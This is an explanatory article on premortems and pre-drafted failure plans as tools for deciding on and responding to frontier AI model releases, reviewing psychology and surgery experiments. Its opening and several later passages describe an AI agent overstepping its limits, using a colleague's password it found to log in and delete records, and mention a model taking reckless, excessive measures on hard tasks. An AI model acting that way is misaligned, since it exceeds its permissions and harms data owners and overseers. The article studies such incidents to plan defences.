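# Premortems and pre-drafted failure plans in frontier AI deployment decisions

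## What premortems and pre-drafted failure plans are

A premortem is an exercise in which a team assumes its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. Project teams use premortems to find a plan's weaknesses while they can still change it. A pre-drafted failure plan is a response to a particular failure, written before it occurs. Emergency planners write these plans so that nobody has to invent the response during the emergency. Both practices could help companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, because these companies deploy models before anyone fully knows how they will behave and may have only hours to act when one behaves badly.

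The failure in question is a misalignment incident, in which a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions and causes or risks harm. Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer by itself, to speed up a slow database. The agent lacks permission to change the database, so it finds a colleague's password in a file, logs in with it and deletes records that were slowing things down. No outsider attacked the system, and the engineer never asked for the deletion. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's April 2026 report on testing its new model, describes real behaviour of this general type. The model's failures were rare, and most involved reckless, excessive measures to finish a difficult task.

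### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein, who studies how people such as firefighters and intensive-care staff make decisions under pressure, devised the premortem. The usual reference is his short magazine article for managers, *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007). The name is a reversal of the medical postmortem. Others can learn from a postmortem, but it comes too late to help the patient. Klein wanted teams to learn what could go wrong while they could still help the project.

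The exercise starts with a briefing, because people who do not know the plan can give only generic reasons for its failure. The leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. In *The Pre-Mortem*, a US National Weather Service handout that condenses a 2003 book by Klein, the leader looks into a crystal ball and sees a complete and embarrassing disaster. The ball does not show the cause, so the team has to explain what went wrong.

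Each person now spends two or three minutes alone, writing down every reason for the failure they can think of, especially those that would normally seem impolitic. Klein reports that at one very large company, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest waned after the chief executive retired. People would probably not raise that possibility at an ordinary kickoff meeting.

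The silence matters because writing privately keeps participants from influencing one another's lists. In *Strategic decisions*, a joint interview with Klein conducted by Sibony and Lovallo, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalled an experiment in which people guess how many coins a jar holds. If they guess independently, the average gets better as the number of guesses grows. If they hear one another, each guess influences the next, and the errors all lean the same way. Kahneman was talking about meetings in general rather than premortems in particular.

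Then the team members take turns reading out one reason each, without repeats, until the group has recorded them all. Klein has the project manager go first. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* recounts a premortem at a technology company that was about to build an analytics system for an aviation programme. The project leader went first to show that the point of the meeting was honest disclosure. After three rounds, the biggest worries on the whiteboard concerned people more than software: slow approvals from senior managers, and users who would resist learning a new system.

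Finally, the manager goes through the list and revises the plan. The National Weather Service handout tells teams to deal with the two or three most serious items at once, hold another meeting on the rest, and reread the list every three or four months. Patty McDermott of MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, gives participants two more minutes to write down what they themselves could do to make a fiasco less likely. The exercise takes an hour at most, and McDermott says half an hour is enough.

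### Why it might work

One rationale for premortems draws on prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. According to a summary in The Ladders, the organisational theorist Karl Weick argued that people find it far easier to imagine the detailed causes of a single outcome than to imagine many possible outcomes and explain each one. An event imagined as having already happened also seems more concrete, so people put more effort into explaining it. Klein adds that people who ask what could go wrong tend to assume, without noticing, that the plan will basically work, which narrows their search. Psychologists have been testing such claims since the 1980s.

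Assuming that a failure has happened helps a team think of possible causes, but it gives no information about probability. A team that comes up with twenty vivid causes still has to work out which are likely.

The other reason is social. A team is usually most harmonious at the start of a project, as McKinsey Quarterly notes, and anyone who raises a problem then can look disloyal. McDermott saw this reluctance at a class that Klein taught in 2022. He gave the audience time to study an agenda with oddities in it and asked for comments, but nobody spoke. When he then asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands went up all over the room. In a premortem, criticism is the assigned task, so a person can show intelligence by finding a flaw that everyone else missed.

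In one of Klein's own cases, a premortem brought out a problem and a solution that members of the team already knew about. The project was to supply military planners with advanced algorithms. During the premortem, a man who had sat silent through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would not easily fit on the laptops used in the field, where it would take hours to run. It then emerged that the developers had already built a shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. The team adopted it. The case shows how a premortem can help, but because Klein chose it to illustrate his own method, it is little evidence of how often premortems help.

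The two reasons lead to different expectations. If assuming failure makes its causes easier to think of, someone working alone should benefit too. If the gain comes from letting doubters speak, it should be largest in teams with a steep hierarchy or a launch date to protect, and an anonymous comment box might work almost as well as a premortem.

A premortem also differs from red teaming, in which a separate group attacks a plan or system to expose its weaknesses. At AI companies, red teaming usually means trying to make a model misbehave. A premortem draws on what the project's own members know, and it can reveal an overworked monitoring team or a missing approval as readily as a flaw in the model.

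Kahneman, who liked the technique, guessed that a premortem on a plan close to adoption would generally lead people to adjust the plan in ways they all saw as improvements, rather than abandon it. If he was right, a premortem just before a release may well add a safeguard but will seldom stop the release, so the company still needs to know what it will do if the safeguard fails.

### The parts of a failure plan

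Suppose a school holds its sports day on an open field. Its plan for a thunderstorm fits on a card:

- **Trigger:** a member of staff hears thunder.
- **Action:** everyone goes into the gym.
- **Authority:** the deputy head gives the order, or the games teacher if the deputy is away.
- **Time limit:** the field is empty within ten minutes, and nobody returns until half an hour after the last thunder.
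- **Message:** the office sends parents a text that it wrote the week before.
- **Rehearsal:** staff have walked the route once with a class, and found out who keeps the key to the gym.

Each line settles a question that people would otherwise argue about once it was raining. If no one is named to give the order, three teachers may each wait for another to give it. The time limit sets how soon the action must follow the trigger and when the school may go back to normal. That second limit makes the order easier to give, because the person giving it isn't cancelling the whole day.

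A plan for the agent with the borrowed password has the same parts. The trigger might be a log entry showing that an agent has used a credential nobody gave it. The action is to suspend the agent and cancel every password it could have read. The engineer on duty has fifteen minutes to do this, needs no one's approval, and must bring the case to a senior colleague within a day. A draft notice to the owners of the data is on file. The company can rehearse the plan with a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through their response to an invented emergency.

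Triggers are the hardest part of a failure plan to write, because people can often disagree about whether a model's behaviour is suspicious. Klein and Kahneman disagreed about a similar problem in a conversation with Sibony and Lovallo. Klein said that a checklist can supply the "then" of an if-then rule, but that in a complex and ambiguous situation it takes expertise to tell whether the "if" has come true. Kahneman replied that people need checklists most in those situations, because a checklist may keep them from being overconfident. They were discussing executives' decisions, but both points also apply to AI deployment. A precise trigger misses cases that nobody foresaw, while a vague one leaves the decision to whoever is on duty, who may have good reasons to want the product to stay up.

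AI companies also make if-then commitments, which are promises to have specific safeguards in place once a model reaches a specific capability. A failure plan also has a trigger, but it responds to something that has gone wrong.

### A release as a series of decisions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines deployment as making an AI system available for its intended use, either internally for the developer's own purposes or externally for private customers or the public. In practice a model goes through more steps, which *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a study of what developers disclose, lists as internal deployment, work with trusted outside testers, trial comparisons among users, availability in certain products and countries, and then general availability.

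Claude Mythos Preview went through only some of these steps. Early in its training, Anthropic saw signs of very strong capabilities. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before allowing wide use by its own staff, to gain assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Internal use began on February 24, 2026. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and Anthropic gave it to a small number of partners for defensive security work only. By April, Anthropic was using the model heavily for coding and data generation, but the public had no access. Anthropic held the model back because of what it had just found, and noted that its published safety policy had not required it to do so.

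Internal use deserves its own place in the series because of the work models do there. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) singles out privileged tasks such as AI research, producing training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core infrastructure, and argues that the controls on this work matter whether or not the public can use the same model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company may use a model internally for its whole lifetime without releasing it.

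Both practices could enter at each of four decisions, though with different work to do.

| Decision | Question for a premortem | What a failure plan must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | How did the model come to damage the company's own systems? | Who may cut off its access when colleagues depend on it |
| Limited release | Why did a partner drop the model after a month? | How partners report trouble, and how fast the company can suspend one customer |
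| General release | Why did the company withdraw the model within a week? | Which signs justify restricting or withdrawing it, and what users get instead |
| Continued use after a warning | Why was it a mistake to leave the model running? | How long it may run while staff investigate, and who decides when that time is up |

A premortem is most useful early, when the plan is still easy to change. Once a warning comes, staff should be carrying out a plan they already have, though it may still be worth spending half an hour imagining that they misread the warning. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies. A failure plan for such a release can do little more than stop further downloads and warn users, so nearly everything depends on the judgement made beforehand.

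### Foresight and handling

Premortems and pre-drafted failure plans belong to different stages of ordinary risk management, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. In a premortem, a company imagines failure to help identify risks. A failure plan is a response drafted in advance, which mitigates risks mainly by making the harm less severe. Whether premortems help a company foresee incidents is therefore a separate question from whether failure plans help it handle them.

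A team can run a good premortem and still lack a workable failure plan, or have a workable plan without foreseeing the failure. Suppose a team foresees in a premortem that an agent might use a password it finds in a file. If nobody then decides who may suspend the agent, the incident can continue all night while people look for a manager. A standing rule to suspend any agent that acts outside its permissions works even against failures that no one imagined. But a detailed plan for the wrong failure may never be used, because its trigger never occurs.

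A premortem can suggest triggers for a pre-drafted failure plan. Klein says the exercise makes a team quicker to notice early signs of trouble, but someone still has to turn such a sign into a rule with a named person and a deadline.

AI companies have particular reason to want both. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) acknowledges that engineers generally prefer designing hazards out to responding to accidents. But it argues that developers need contingency plans for when their pre-release assessments fall short, because the behaviour of frontier models is hard to foresee even with testing. Anthropic similarly conceded that it had discovered oversights late in its evaluations of Mythos Preview and was not confident that it had found all such problems.

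The evidence on the two questions comes from controlled experiments, from spaceflight and defence, and from AI companies' own documents. Experiments that randomly assign people either to assume a plan has failed or to criticise it in the usual way can isolate the effect of the instruction. But researchers typically measure the reasons people list or how confident they are, and a longer list of reasons doesn't show that an incident would be prevented. Spaceflight and defence show whether large organisations can keep such practices up for years with lives at stake, but they offer no comparison group, and a space agency often understands its hardware better than an AI company understands its models. AI companies' documents show what the companies have promised and whom they have put in charge, but a company may not use its written policy, or may have good plans that it keeps private.

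Real incidents are the most direct evidence, but also the easiest to misread. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies involved, and prevented incidents usually leave no public trace. Hindsight bias also makes it hard for people who know how an event turned out to recall how uncertain it seemed beforehand, so a failure that surprised everyone starts to look like one that any competent team would have foreseen.

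## Experiments on imagining that a plan has failed

The best-known evidence for premortems is a single result from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. They asked people to explain events, and compared those who treated the event as certain with those who treated it only as possible. According to *The premortem*, Collins's short review of the research, people who treated the event as certain gave about 30% more reasons. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of the additional reasons.

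### How the 30% figure changed

In his 2007 article on the premortem, Klein wrote that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins contrasts this with the original finding. Mitchell and her colleagues had counted reasons, but Klein presented their count as a measure of accuracy.

The word "correctly" matters because a reason can be correct only if it explains something that happened. When a team imagines that its product launch failed, the failure has no true cause, so nobody can mark the team's list of reasons right or wrong. To test for correctness, researchers would have to collect people's reasons in advance, wait for the real outcome and compare the reasons with what happened. Klein's article cites no other research and otherwise relies on anecdotes.

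The mistake spread along with the method. *Harvard Business Review*'s guide to project management reprinted Klein's sentence unchanged, and the software company iDoneThis repeated it on its blog. A manager who sees the figure in either place could easily conclude that a premortem makes a team 30% better at predicting what will go wrong, which no experiment has shown.

The original finding still has some value. If the extra reasons are as good as the others, a team that lists thirteen reasons is more likely to name the cause that matters than a team that lists ten. But the extra three could also just restate the first ten.

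Prospective hindsight combines two assumptions, that the event lies in the past and that it definitely happened. Accounts of the 1989 study attribute its results to certainty. A second-hand summary by iDoneThis adds that people who thought of an outcome as certain found reasons more efficiently and often in more detail. If certainty produces the effect, the crystal ball is unnecessary, and a leader could get the same effect by announcing that the release is going to fail and asking why.

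The time frame may still affect which kind of cause people think of. *Temporal Perspective and Attributions* (1992) asked people to imagine themselves or someone else succeeding or failing in the past, present or future. In a second study, which included a delay, people explained their own exam results. Earlier experiments had disagreed about whether distance in time makes people blame the person or the situation. The paper reconciles them by proposing that distance in time instead changes whether people name lasting causes, such as a lack of ability, or temporary ones, such as a bad night's sleep. The distinction matters to a project team because a lasting weakness will still be there at the next release.

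Asking for more reasons can also make failure seem less likely. In *Integrating Temporal Biases* (Sanna and Schwarz, 2004), students listed either three or twelve thoughts about success or failure, some before a real exam and some just after learning their grades. Their judgements depended on how easily the thoughts came as well as on their content. Most people can easily name three ways to fail an exam, but by the ninth or tenth they are struggling, and they may take the difficulty as a sign that failure is less likely than they thought. A leader who insists on twenty causes from each person might therefore leave the team more confident than one who stops at five. Klein's two or three minutes of private writing probably avoid the problem, because the time ends before most people run out of ideas.

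### Confidence in a plan

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, studied how the exercise affects people's confidence in a plan. They asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak under five conditions. In one, students assumed that the plan had failed and explained why. In others, they listed the plan's pros and cons, or only its cons. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either kind of list.

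The comparison with listing only cons is the most useful because both exercises focus on the plan's faults. The difference in their results therefore suggests that assuming failure adds something to ordinary criticism. Veinott and colleagues attributed the premortem's effect to its certainty that the plan has failed and its focus on the reasons for failure. One of the three researchers had invented the technique, so replications by people with no stake in it would be valuable.

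The students then thought up solutions, and their confidence rose again, most of all among those who had done the premortem. These students may have found and fixed real faults in the plan. Or they may have worried themselves by imagining failure and then felt better once they had written down some remedies, whether or not the remedies would work. Nobody carried out the lockdown plan, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. If the second is right, a premortem that ends with a list of fixes could reassure an AI company's managers about a model release that is no safer than before.

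*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) compared imagined failure with imagined success. The 53 participants, all students, read an email from a university's computing staff about a possible security breach. The email gave everyone five days to change their password or lose access to the network. Each student rated, from 0 to 100, how likely this plan was to succeed and how well they understood it. Some then imagined that the plan had failed catastrophically and explained why, some imagined that it had succeeded and explained why (the researchers call this a "promortem"), and some did an unrelated task. Everyone then rated the plan again.

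Confidence fell more after the premortem than in the other two conditions. If the exercises had no effect, a difference that large would occur about one time in forty. Keysor and colleagues give its size as 0.81 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call large. Ratings of understanding moved in a similar way, but not clearly enough to rule out chance. The true effect on confidence could be a good deal smaller, because each condition had only about 18 students and small experiments that reach statistical significance tend to overstate effects.

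A second experiment, with 43 students, compared people who did a premortem alone with people who did one in a group. Keysor and colleagues expected groups to lose more confidence but found no significant difference. The test statistic and p-value on their poster do not match, probably because of a misplaced decimal point, but the difference is far from significant either way. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a small or moderate difference.

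In Keysor's experiment, people working alone lost about as much confidence as people in groups, which fits the idea that assuming failure makes its causes easier to think of. The experiment couldn't test whether a premortem also helps doubters speak up, because no student had a boss who had approved the email about passwords or a bonus that depended on it.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident in the plan to begin with. People are usually overconfident. When researchers asked finance chiefs of American companies for ranges that they were 80% sure would contain future stock-market returns, only 33% of the ranges did. A technique that makes such people less sure will often make their confidence more accurate, but it would also lower the confidence of people with a sound plan. A company would want a premortem to lower confidence more when the plan is bad. Veinott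 and Keysor each used a single plan, so neither experiment could show whether it does.

### Explaining a failure makes it seem likelier

These drops in confidence call for caution because people who explain why something might happen come to think it more likely, as the psychologist Derek Koehler set out in 1991. A football fan who is asked to explain how the home team could lose on Saturday will tend to rate a defeat as more likely than she did a minute earlier, although she has learned nothing new about either team.

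A premortem asks people to do the same thing with their own project, so some of the lost confidence may come from explaining a failure, whether or not anyone found a real fault. It is hard to say how much. If explaining were the only cause, Keysor's students who explained a success should have become more confident. They ended up more confident than the premortem group, but not detectably more so than students who had done an unrelated task. Perhaps they were already so sure that people could change a password in five days that their confidence had little room to rise.

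The effect can also distort a team's priorities. Suppose a team preparing to release an AI agent spends its half hour explaining how the agent leaked customers' data. Its members may leave more worried about leaks than about the agent deleting files, simply because they explained leaks. They might then put their effort into preventing the failure they can explain best. The private writing in Klein's procedure offers some protection, because different people will probably start from different failures.

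In three experiments, psychologists had people explain either one or two hypothetical outcomes before judging what was likely to happen. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias, even when it was not the opposite of the first, because people went on to consider other possibilities by themselves. The benefit depended on how plausible they found the second outcome. A premortem usually asks for many causes of one outcome, failure, so even a long list of causes doesn't explain a second outcome. A team that wants a realistic estimate of the risk could spend a few more minutes explaining how the release went well before writing down a probability.

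### The torpedo fuse

In 2016, Gallop, Willy and Bischoff published the premortem experiment that comes closest to a test of foresight. Collins describes it in detail. The researchers recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, randomly assigned them to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes to the same plan, a project to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that until then had exploded only on contact. A proximity fuse sets off the torpedo when it comes near its target.

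The problem came from a real case, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. A panel of senior faculty scored the teams' work without knowing which technique each team had used. They rated each risk for creativity and plausibility, and each proposed change for creativity and usefulness. A risk or change counted as "quality" only if it scored above 70 on both. The panel also checked whether any team had named the "black swans", the potentially catastrophic risks that the original project team had missed.

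The premortem teams identified significantly more quality risks, proposed more effective changes and were better at finding the black swans. This is much stronger evidence than a count of reasons, because experienced professionals took part, the scorers didn't know which technique each team had used, and the panel could check the answers against a list of real failures. Brainstorming was also a serious comparison, because many teams would do it anyway.

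The researchers also watched the sessions and recorded how often people raised a new risk, built on someone else's idea, gave a different perspective or criticised an idea. Participants rated the collaboration afterwards. The researchers concluded that the premortem had worked by countering what they call deliberate ignorance and by making it easier for people to offer differing views. If they are right, part of the benefit is social, even in a team with no stake in the plan.

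The 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, which makes between 17 and 25 teams, or about ten for each technique. People in the same team influence one another, so the number of teams matters more than the number of people, and the evidence is weaker than 101 independent participants would provide. All the teams worked on the same case. If the missed risks in that case happened to be of a kind that premortems bring out, another case might have produced different results.

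A longer list of risks can also contain more false alarms. A team that lists forty risks is more likely to include the real one than a team that lists ten, even if it has no better idea of what will happen. The quality threshold excludes silly suggestions, but a plausible risk that never materialises still takes time to investigate. In an AI company, the people who would investigate are often the ones who run the safety tests.

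Still, the torpedo project is reasonably comparable to some AI releases. It added a new component to a weapon that people already understood, and its worst risks were ones that capable people had overlooked. A developer that gives an existing model control of a web browser is in a similar position. The comparison does not hold for failures that nobody has yet seen in any form, because the panel could recognise a black swan in a team's list only after such a failure had happened.

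### Plans that people carried out

In most of these experiments, participants evaluated a plan but did not carry it out. *Premortem light* (2016) describes an experiment by researchers at Michigan Technological University in which participants did carry out their plans. Working in small teams, 48 students in the university's Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students to become military officers, tackled six unfamiliar challenges on an outdoor course. Each team used a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half.

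The teams made better plans and statistically fewer errors when they used the premortem. They were also less likely to fixate on one approach, and the extra step did not make the course take longer overall. A fuller account of the work, which gives the number of cadets as 52, also reports fewer fouls and less fixation, with no change in planning or execution time.

Every team tried both methods, so the researchers could compare each team with itself, and the result does not depend on whether the stronger teams happened to get the premortem. But the cadets knew which method they were using, and a team that has just done something new may try harder. The challenges were also short, and the teams learned the result of each plan almost immediately. A team releasing a model may wait months to learn whether its fears were justified, and by then its members may have forgotten what they wrote.

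The same group of researchers also compared the premortem with a similar method, in which people describe the worst-case scenario for a plan. In one experiment, 72 members of university organisations evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task. The two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions, with no statistically significant difference. In another, 82 people worked face to face on a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the premortem produced more reasons. Groups produced more solutions than individuals.

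The increase in the number of reasons, the benefit originally claimed for premortems, appeared in only one of the two experiments. The plans differed in complexity and in whether participants already knew them, and either difference could explain the mixed result. In both experiments, however, the two methods led people to different categories of reasons and solutions. A company that already asks its staff for worst cases might therefore learn something from a premortem even if it produces no more reasons.

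### Blaming outside causes

The largest set of premortem experiments is also the least encouraging. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in total, about four times as many as Veinott, Gallop and the Michigan researchers tested combined. Gandhi and colleagues preregistered the three main studies, recording their plans beforehand so that they could not quietly change the analysis to suit the results. They also presented the work in the Academy of Management's 2022 proceedings.

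Participants came from websites where people do short tasks for pay. In the first study, 937 people predicted NBA basketball playoff results. In the second, 708 made predictions for fantasy football, a game in which players score points according to how real footballers perform. In the third, 615 people set themselves a health goal, and in the pilot, 85 people estimated how many of 20 anagrams they would solve. In every study except the one on health goals, participants earned money according to how well they did.

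Each person first made a prediction or set a goal. People in the premortem condition then imagined a bad outcome and listed at least two reasons for it. Others did a "preparade", imagining a good outcome, or a "preflection", imagining an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad. Some did no exercise. Each study used three of these four conditions. Participants could then try to improve their prospects, such as by researching the question or revising their prediction. They reported their confidence after this step, except in the pilot, where they reported it before.

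Confidence was lower after a premortem, especially compared with the preparade. This agrees with Veinott and Keysor, but this study had a much larger sample and used some real money. People who imagined failing were also more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less likely to mention their own skill or effort. Gandhi and colleagues found no difference between the conditions in whether people took action to improve their results.

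Luck does decide many basketball games, so someone who blames it for a loss may be right. The comparison with imagined success largely answers this objection, because luck decides wins as well as losses. People who thought of luck more when they imagined losing than when they imagined winning were applying two standards to the same contest. Psychologists call this self-serving attribution, and a premortem can prompt it because it asks people to explain their own failure.

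The effect would seriously handicap a deployment decision, because a misalignment incident can be blamed on many outside causes. A team could write that a rival's launch had forced it to deploy, that a customer had given the agent too many permissions, or that the model had done something nobody could have predicted. Any of these might be true, but a team can't do much about them, whereas it can do something about an understaffed monitoring rota or a test it skipped to save a week.

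The effect may not be as strong in a real team. Gandhi's participants worked alone and explained their own personal outcomes. In a team, a cause outside one person's control is often within someone else's. If an engineer blames the approval process and the manager who runs it blames the testing, the team's combined list may cover everyone's faults even though nobody has admitted their own. This works only if the team members come from different parts of the company. Members who all do the same job may quickly agree that the fault lay elsewhere.

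Klein would probably add that the participants were not doing a premortem as he designed it. They had no project manager to read out the first reason, no shared list and no meeting to revise the plan. He has complained about diluted versions before. In the title of a 2019 manuscript, which Gandhi and colleagues cite, he and two co-authors accused Wall Street of misusing premortems and rendering a powerful tool "flaccid". The complaint is fair, but many companies will also run a diluted version, so the findings are a reasonable guide to what those companies should expect.

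The steps that Gandhi's participants skipped might also explain why they took no more action than anyone else. Gallop's teams had to recommend changes as part of the task, and the cadets went straight from planning to carrying out their plans. For Gandhi's participants, doing more research or revising a prediction was optional. Comparing such different experiments is risky, but together they suggest that a premortem changes what people do when something obliges them to act on it. Otherwise, it may lower their confidence without changing the plan.

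McDermott's extra two minutes on what participants themselves could do look like a sensible correction. So does a rule that everyone must name at least one cause within the team's control. Gandhi's experiments included neither step, so it is unknown whether such a rule would undo the shift in blame, but this would be easy to test.

### Training national risk analysts

Other exercises are also meant to stop people from seeing only the evidence that suits their plan. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested a short course with people who assess dangers such as floods, pandemics and war for a European government. The experiment did not involve a premortem, but it is useful here because the participants do roughly the same job as an AI company's risk staff.

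The researchers ran the study at the conference that ended a national risk assessment in autumn 2022, in a country they agreed not to name. Of the 71 analysts who took part, 56 completed both tests, and those 56 were between 50% and 60% of all the country's national risk analysts. The comparison group was 118 master's students on courses about risk, of whom 116 completed both tests.

The tests measured confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that would support a belief instead of evidence that could refute it. Some questions followed a classic puzzle. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people choose which to turn over to test the claim that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose the E and the 4. The 7 is a better choice than the 4, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would refute the claim and nothing on the back of the 4 could.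 The researchers also wrote similar questions about national risks.

Between the two tests, participants heard a 15-minute lecture on biases in decision-making and worked through Carter Racing, a business exercise modelled on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The training took about 40 minutes in total. Both groups showed less confirmation bias afterwards, and the analysts improved as much as the students did. The analysts had also been less biased than the students before the training, on both general questions and questions about risk. After training, the analysts still gave the biased answer to more than a third of the questions.

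Heerma van Voss and colleagues had no group that took both tests without the training, so some of the improvement may have come from practice rather than the training. They gave half the participants one question set first and half the other, which rules out the possibility that the second test was easier. They measured bias on puzzles and did not check whether the analysts went on to make better forecasts.

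For premortems, the most useful result may be that the professional analysts, who averaged nearly nineteen years of work experience, gained as much as the students. This is some reason to think that Veinott and Keysor's findings, which came from students, carry over to experienced staff, who might have less to learn from such exercises. However, a lecture and a case study are a different treatment from imagining a failure.

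The researchers also asked participants how biased they thought they were compared with the average person. Both groups thought they were less biased than average, and these opinions were unrelated to how biased they turned out to be. An AI company would therefore be unwise to let teams decide for themselves whether they need a premortem, because the team that feels most objective about its own model may need one as much as any other.

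### Foresight and prevention

Researchers have measured several different outcomes in premortem experiments, and they had a real result to compare with people's plans or fears in only two cases.

| Experiment | What they compared the premortem with | What they recorded | Link to a real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues (certainty only, no full premortem) | Treating the event as possible | Number of reasons | None |
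| Veinott and colleagues | Pros and cons, cons alone and other conditions | Confidence, before and after solutions | None |
| Gallop and colleagues | Brainstorming | Expert ratings of risks and changes | One historical case |
| *Premortem light* | The team's usual planning | Quality of plans, fixation, errors and time | Short field tasks |
| Keysor and colleagues | Imagined success, or an unrelated task | Confidence and understanding | None |
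| Gandhi and colleagues | Imagined success, an open outcome, or no exercise | Confidence, type of cause, action taken | None in the reported results |

None of these experiments followed real projects to measure the outcomes that matter to a company deploying a model: whether participants in a premortem predicted the failures that later occurred, and whether holding the premortem made failure less likely.

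The first would be fairly easy to study. Before each release, a company could randomly assign some teams to do a premortem and the others to do their ordinary risk review, then seal the lists of failures they produced. Six months later, someone who did not know which method each team had used would compare the lists with what actually went wrong. The comparison should count the listed failures that never happened as well as the ones that did, because otherwise longer lists would have an advantage.

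A team that foresees a failure will usually try to prevent it, and if the team succeeds, its correct prediction will look like a false alarm. Researchers could ask teams to record each change they made because of their list of possible failures, but they would still have to guess what would have happened without the list.

Prevention is therefore better measured by how often incidents occur, but this takes far more releases than any company has. Suppose that one release in ten leads to a notable incident and that a premortem cuts this to one in twenty, a large benefit for an hour's work. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance threshold, researchers would need more than 400 releases with a premortem and as many without. Near misses are a more practical measure. Each time a monitor blocks an agent from using a password that nobody gave it, the company learns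 something about its earlier predictions without waiting for anyone to get hurt.

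## Experiments on deciding the response in advance

A team that foresees a failure still has to act when it comes, and people often don't do what they meant to do. Only about half of those who want to exercise, for example, go on to do it. In 1993 the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer suggested that people with a goal should also decide when and how they will act on it, in the form "if X happens, I will do Y". He called such a decision an implementation intention. Someone who wants to eat more fruit might decide, "If I am looking for a snack, I will eat an apple first."

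A pre-drafted failure plan pairs a trigger with an action, as does an implementation intention, which is a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". Experiments on implementation intentions can therefore show whether deciding in advance changes what people do, although most of them study individual behaviour rather than how companies handle emergencies.

### How much if-then plans help

Gollwitzer's explanation, reviewed in *If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021), has two parts. Making the plan keeps the "if" situation ready in a person's mind, so they notice it more easily. It also ties the situation to the response in memory, so they start to act almost automatically, without weighing up the decision again. That would suit an engineer on night duty, who may be tired and busy with something else when an alarm goes off.

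In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants in total. According to Gollwitzer and Oettingen's (2011) summary, if-then plans improved people's success by 0.65 standard deviations on top of the effect of having a goal. This means a typical person with a plan did better than about 74% of people who had only the goal, compared with 50% if plans made no difference.

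*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025), a much larger analysis of 642 tests, found a smaller benefit. The effect on behaviour, as opposed to thoughts and feelings, was 0.27 standard deviations, so a typical planner did better than about 61% of the comparison group.

Even that may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish an experiment that worked. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, a glossary entry on the technique, gives an average effect of 0.36 across all outcomes. Correcting for missing studies lowers this to 0.35 by one method and 0.15 by another. At 0.15, a typical planner would do better than only 56% of people without a plan. The effect is probably real, since even the stricter method puts it between 0.08 and 0.22, but a written plan is unlikely to transform behaviour by itself.

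Two field studies show how widely the benefit can vary. In one, researchers asked women at an English medical practice to specify when, where and how they would make an appointment for cervical screening. Within three months, 92% had attended, compared with 69% of the women who made no plan. In the other, callers asked registered Democrats in Pennsylvania to plan how they would get to the polls. Turnout was 43.8% among the people assigned to a call and 42.9% among those who were not. Callers never reached many of the voters, and after adjusting for this the researchers put the gain at 4.1 percentage points. That is far below the 23 points in the screening study, where the women had all returned a questionnaire and were already keen to attend.

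Sheeran and colleagues likewise found larger effects among people who were highly motivated to reach their goal. A company's plan to withdraw a dangerous model will therefore help most if the people in charge already want to withdraw such models. According to Chou's *Implementation Intentions*, a consultant's guide to the research, plans in a true if-then form also had a larger average effect (0.43) than looser schedules (0.29).

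### Checklists in the operating room

The best experiment on written plans for emergencies comes from surgery. In 2013 Alex Arriaga and colleagues reported a trial in which 17 operating-room teams, from one academic medical centre and two community hospitals, went through 106 simulated crises. These included severe allergic reactions, air bubbles in the bloodstream and cardiac arrest, according to NEJM Clinician. Each team had a set of crisis checklists for half of its scenarios, chosen at random, and worked from memory in the rest.

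The teams missed 23% of the critical steps when they worked from memory and 6% when they used the checklists. In an emergency with twenty critical steps, that would mean missing four or five from memory and about one with the checklists.

As in the experiment with cadets and shortened premortems, each team served as its own comparison. 2 Minute Medicine's *Surgical crisis checklists improve performance during operating room crisis simulations* reports that 97% of participants would want the staff to use a checklist if they were the patient. Nurses and anaesthetists were responsible for most of the steps, and there was no sign that the surgeon's participation affected the results. An AI company would also want its plans to work without its most senior person, who may be asleep when an incident starts.

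The trial measured whether teams followed the right steps, which the checklists listed. That is a fair test in medicine, where doctors have good evidence about what to do. In an earlier pilot, researchers picked twelve of the most frequent operating-room crises, drew 46 measures of essential care from medical evidence, and developed a checklist for each crisis. Nobody could yet do the same for misaligned models, so a checklist might lead a company's staff to carry out every step of the wrong response.

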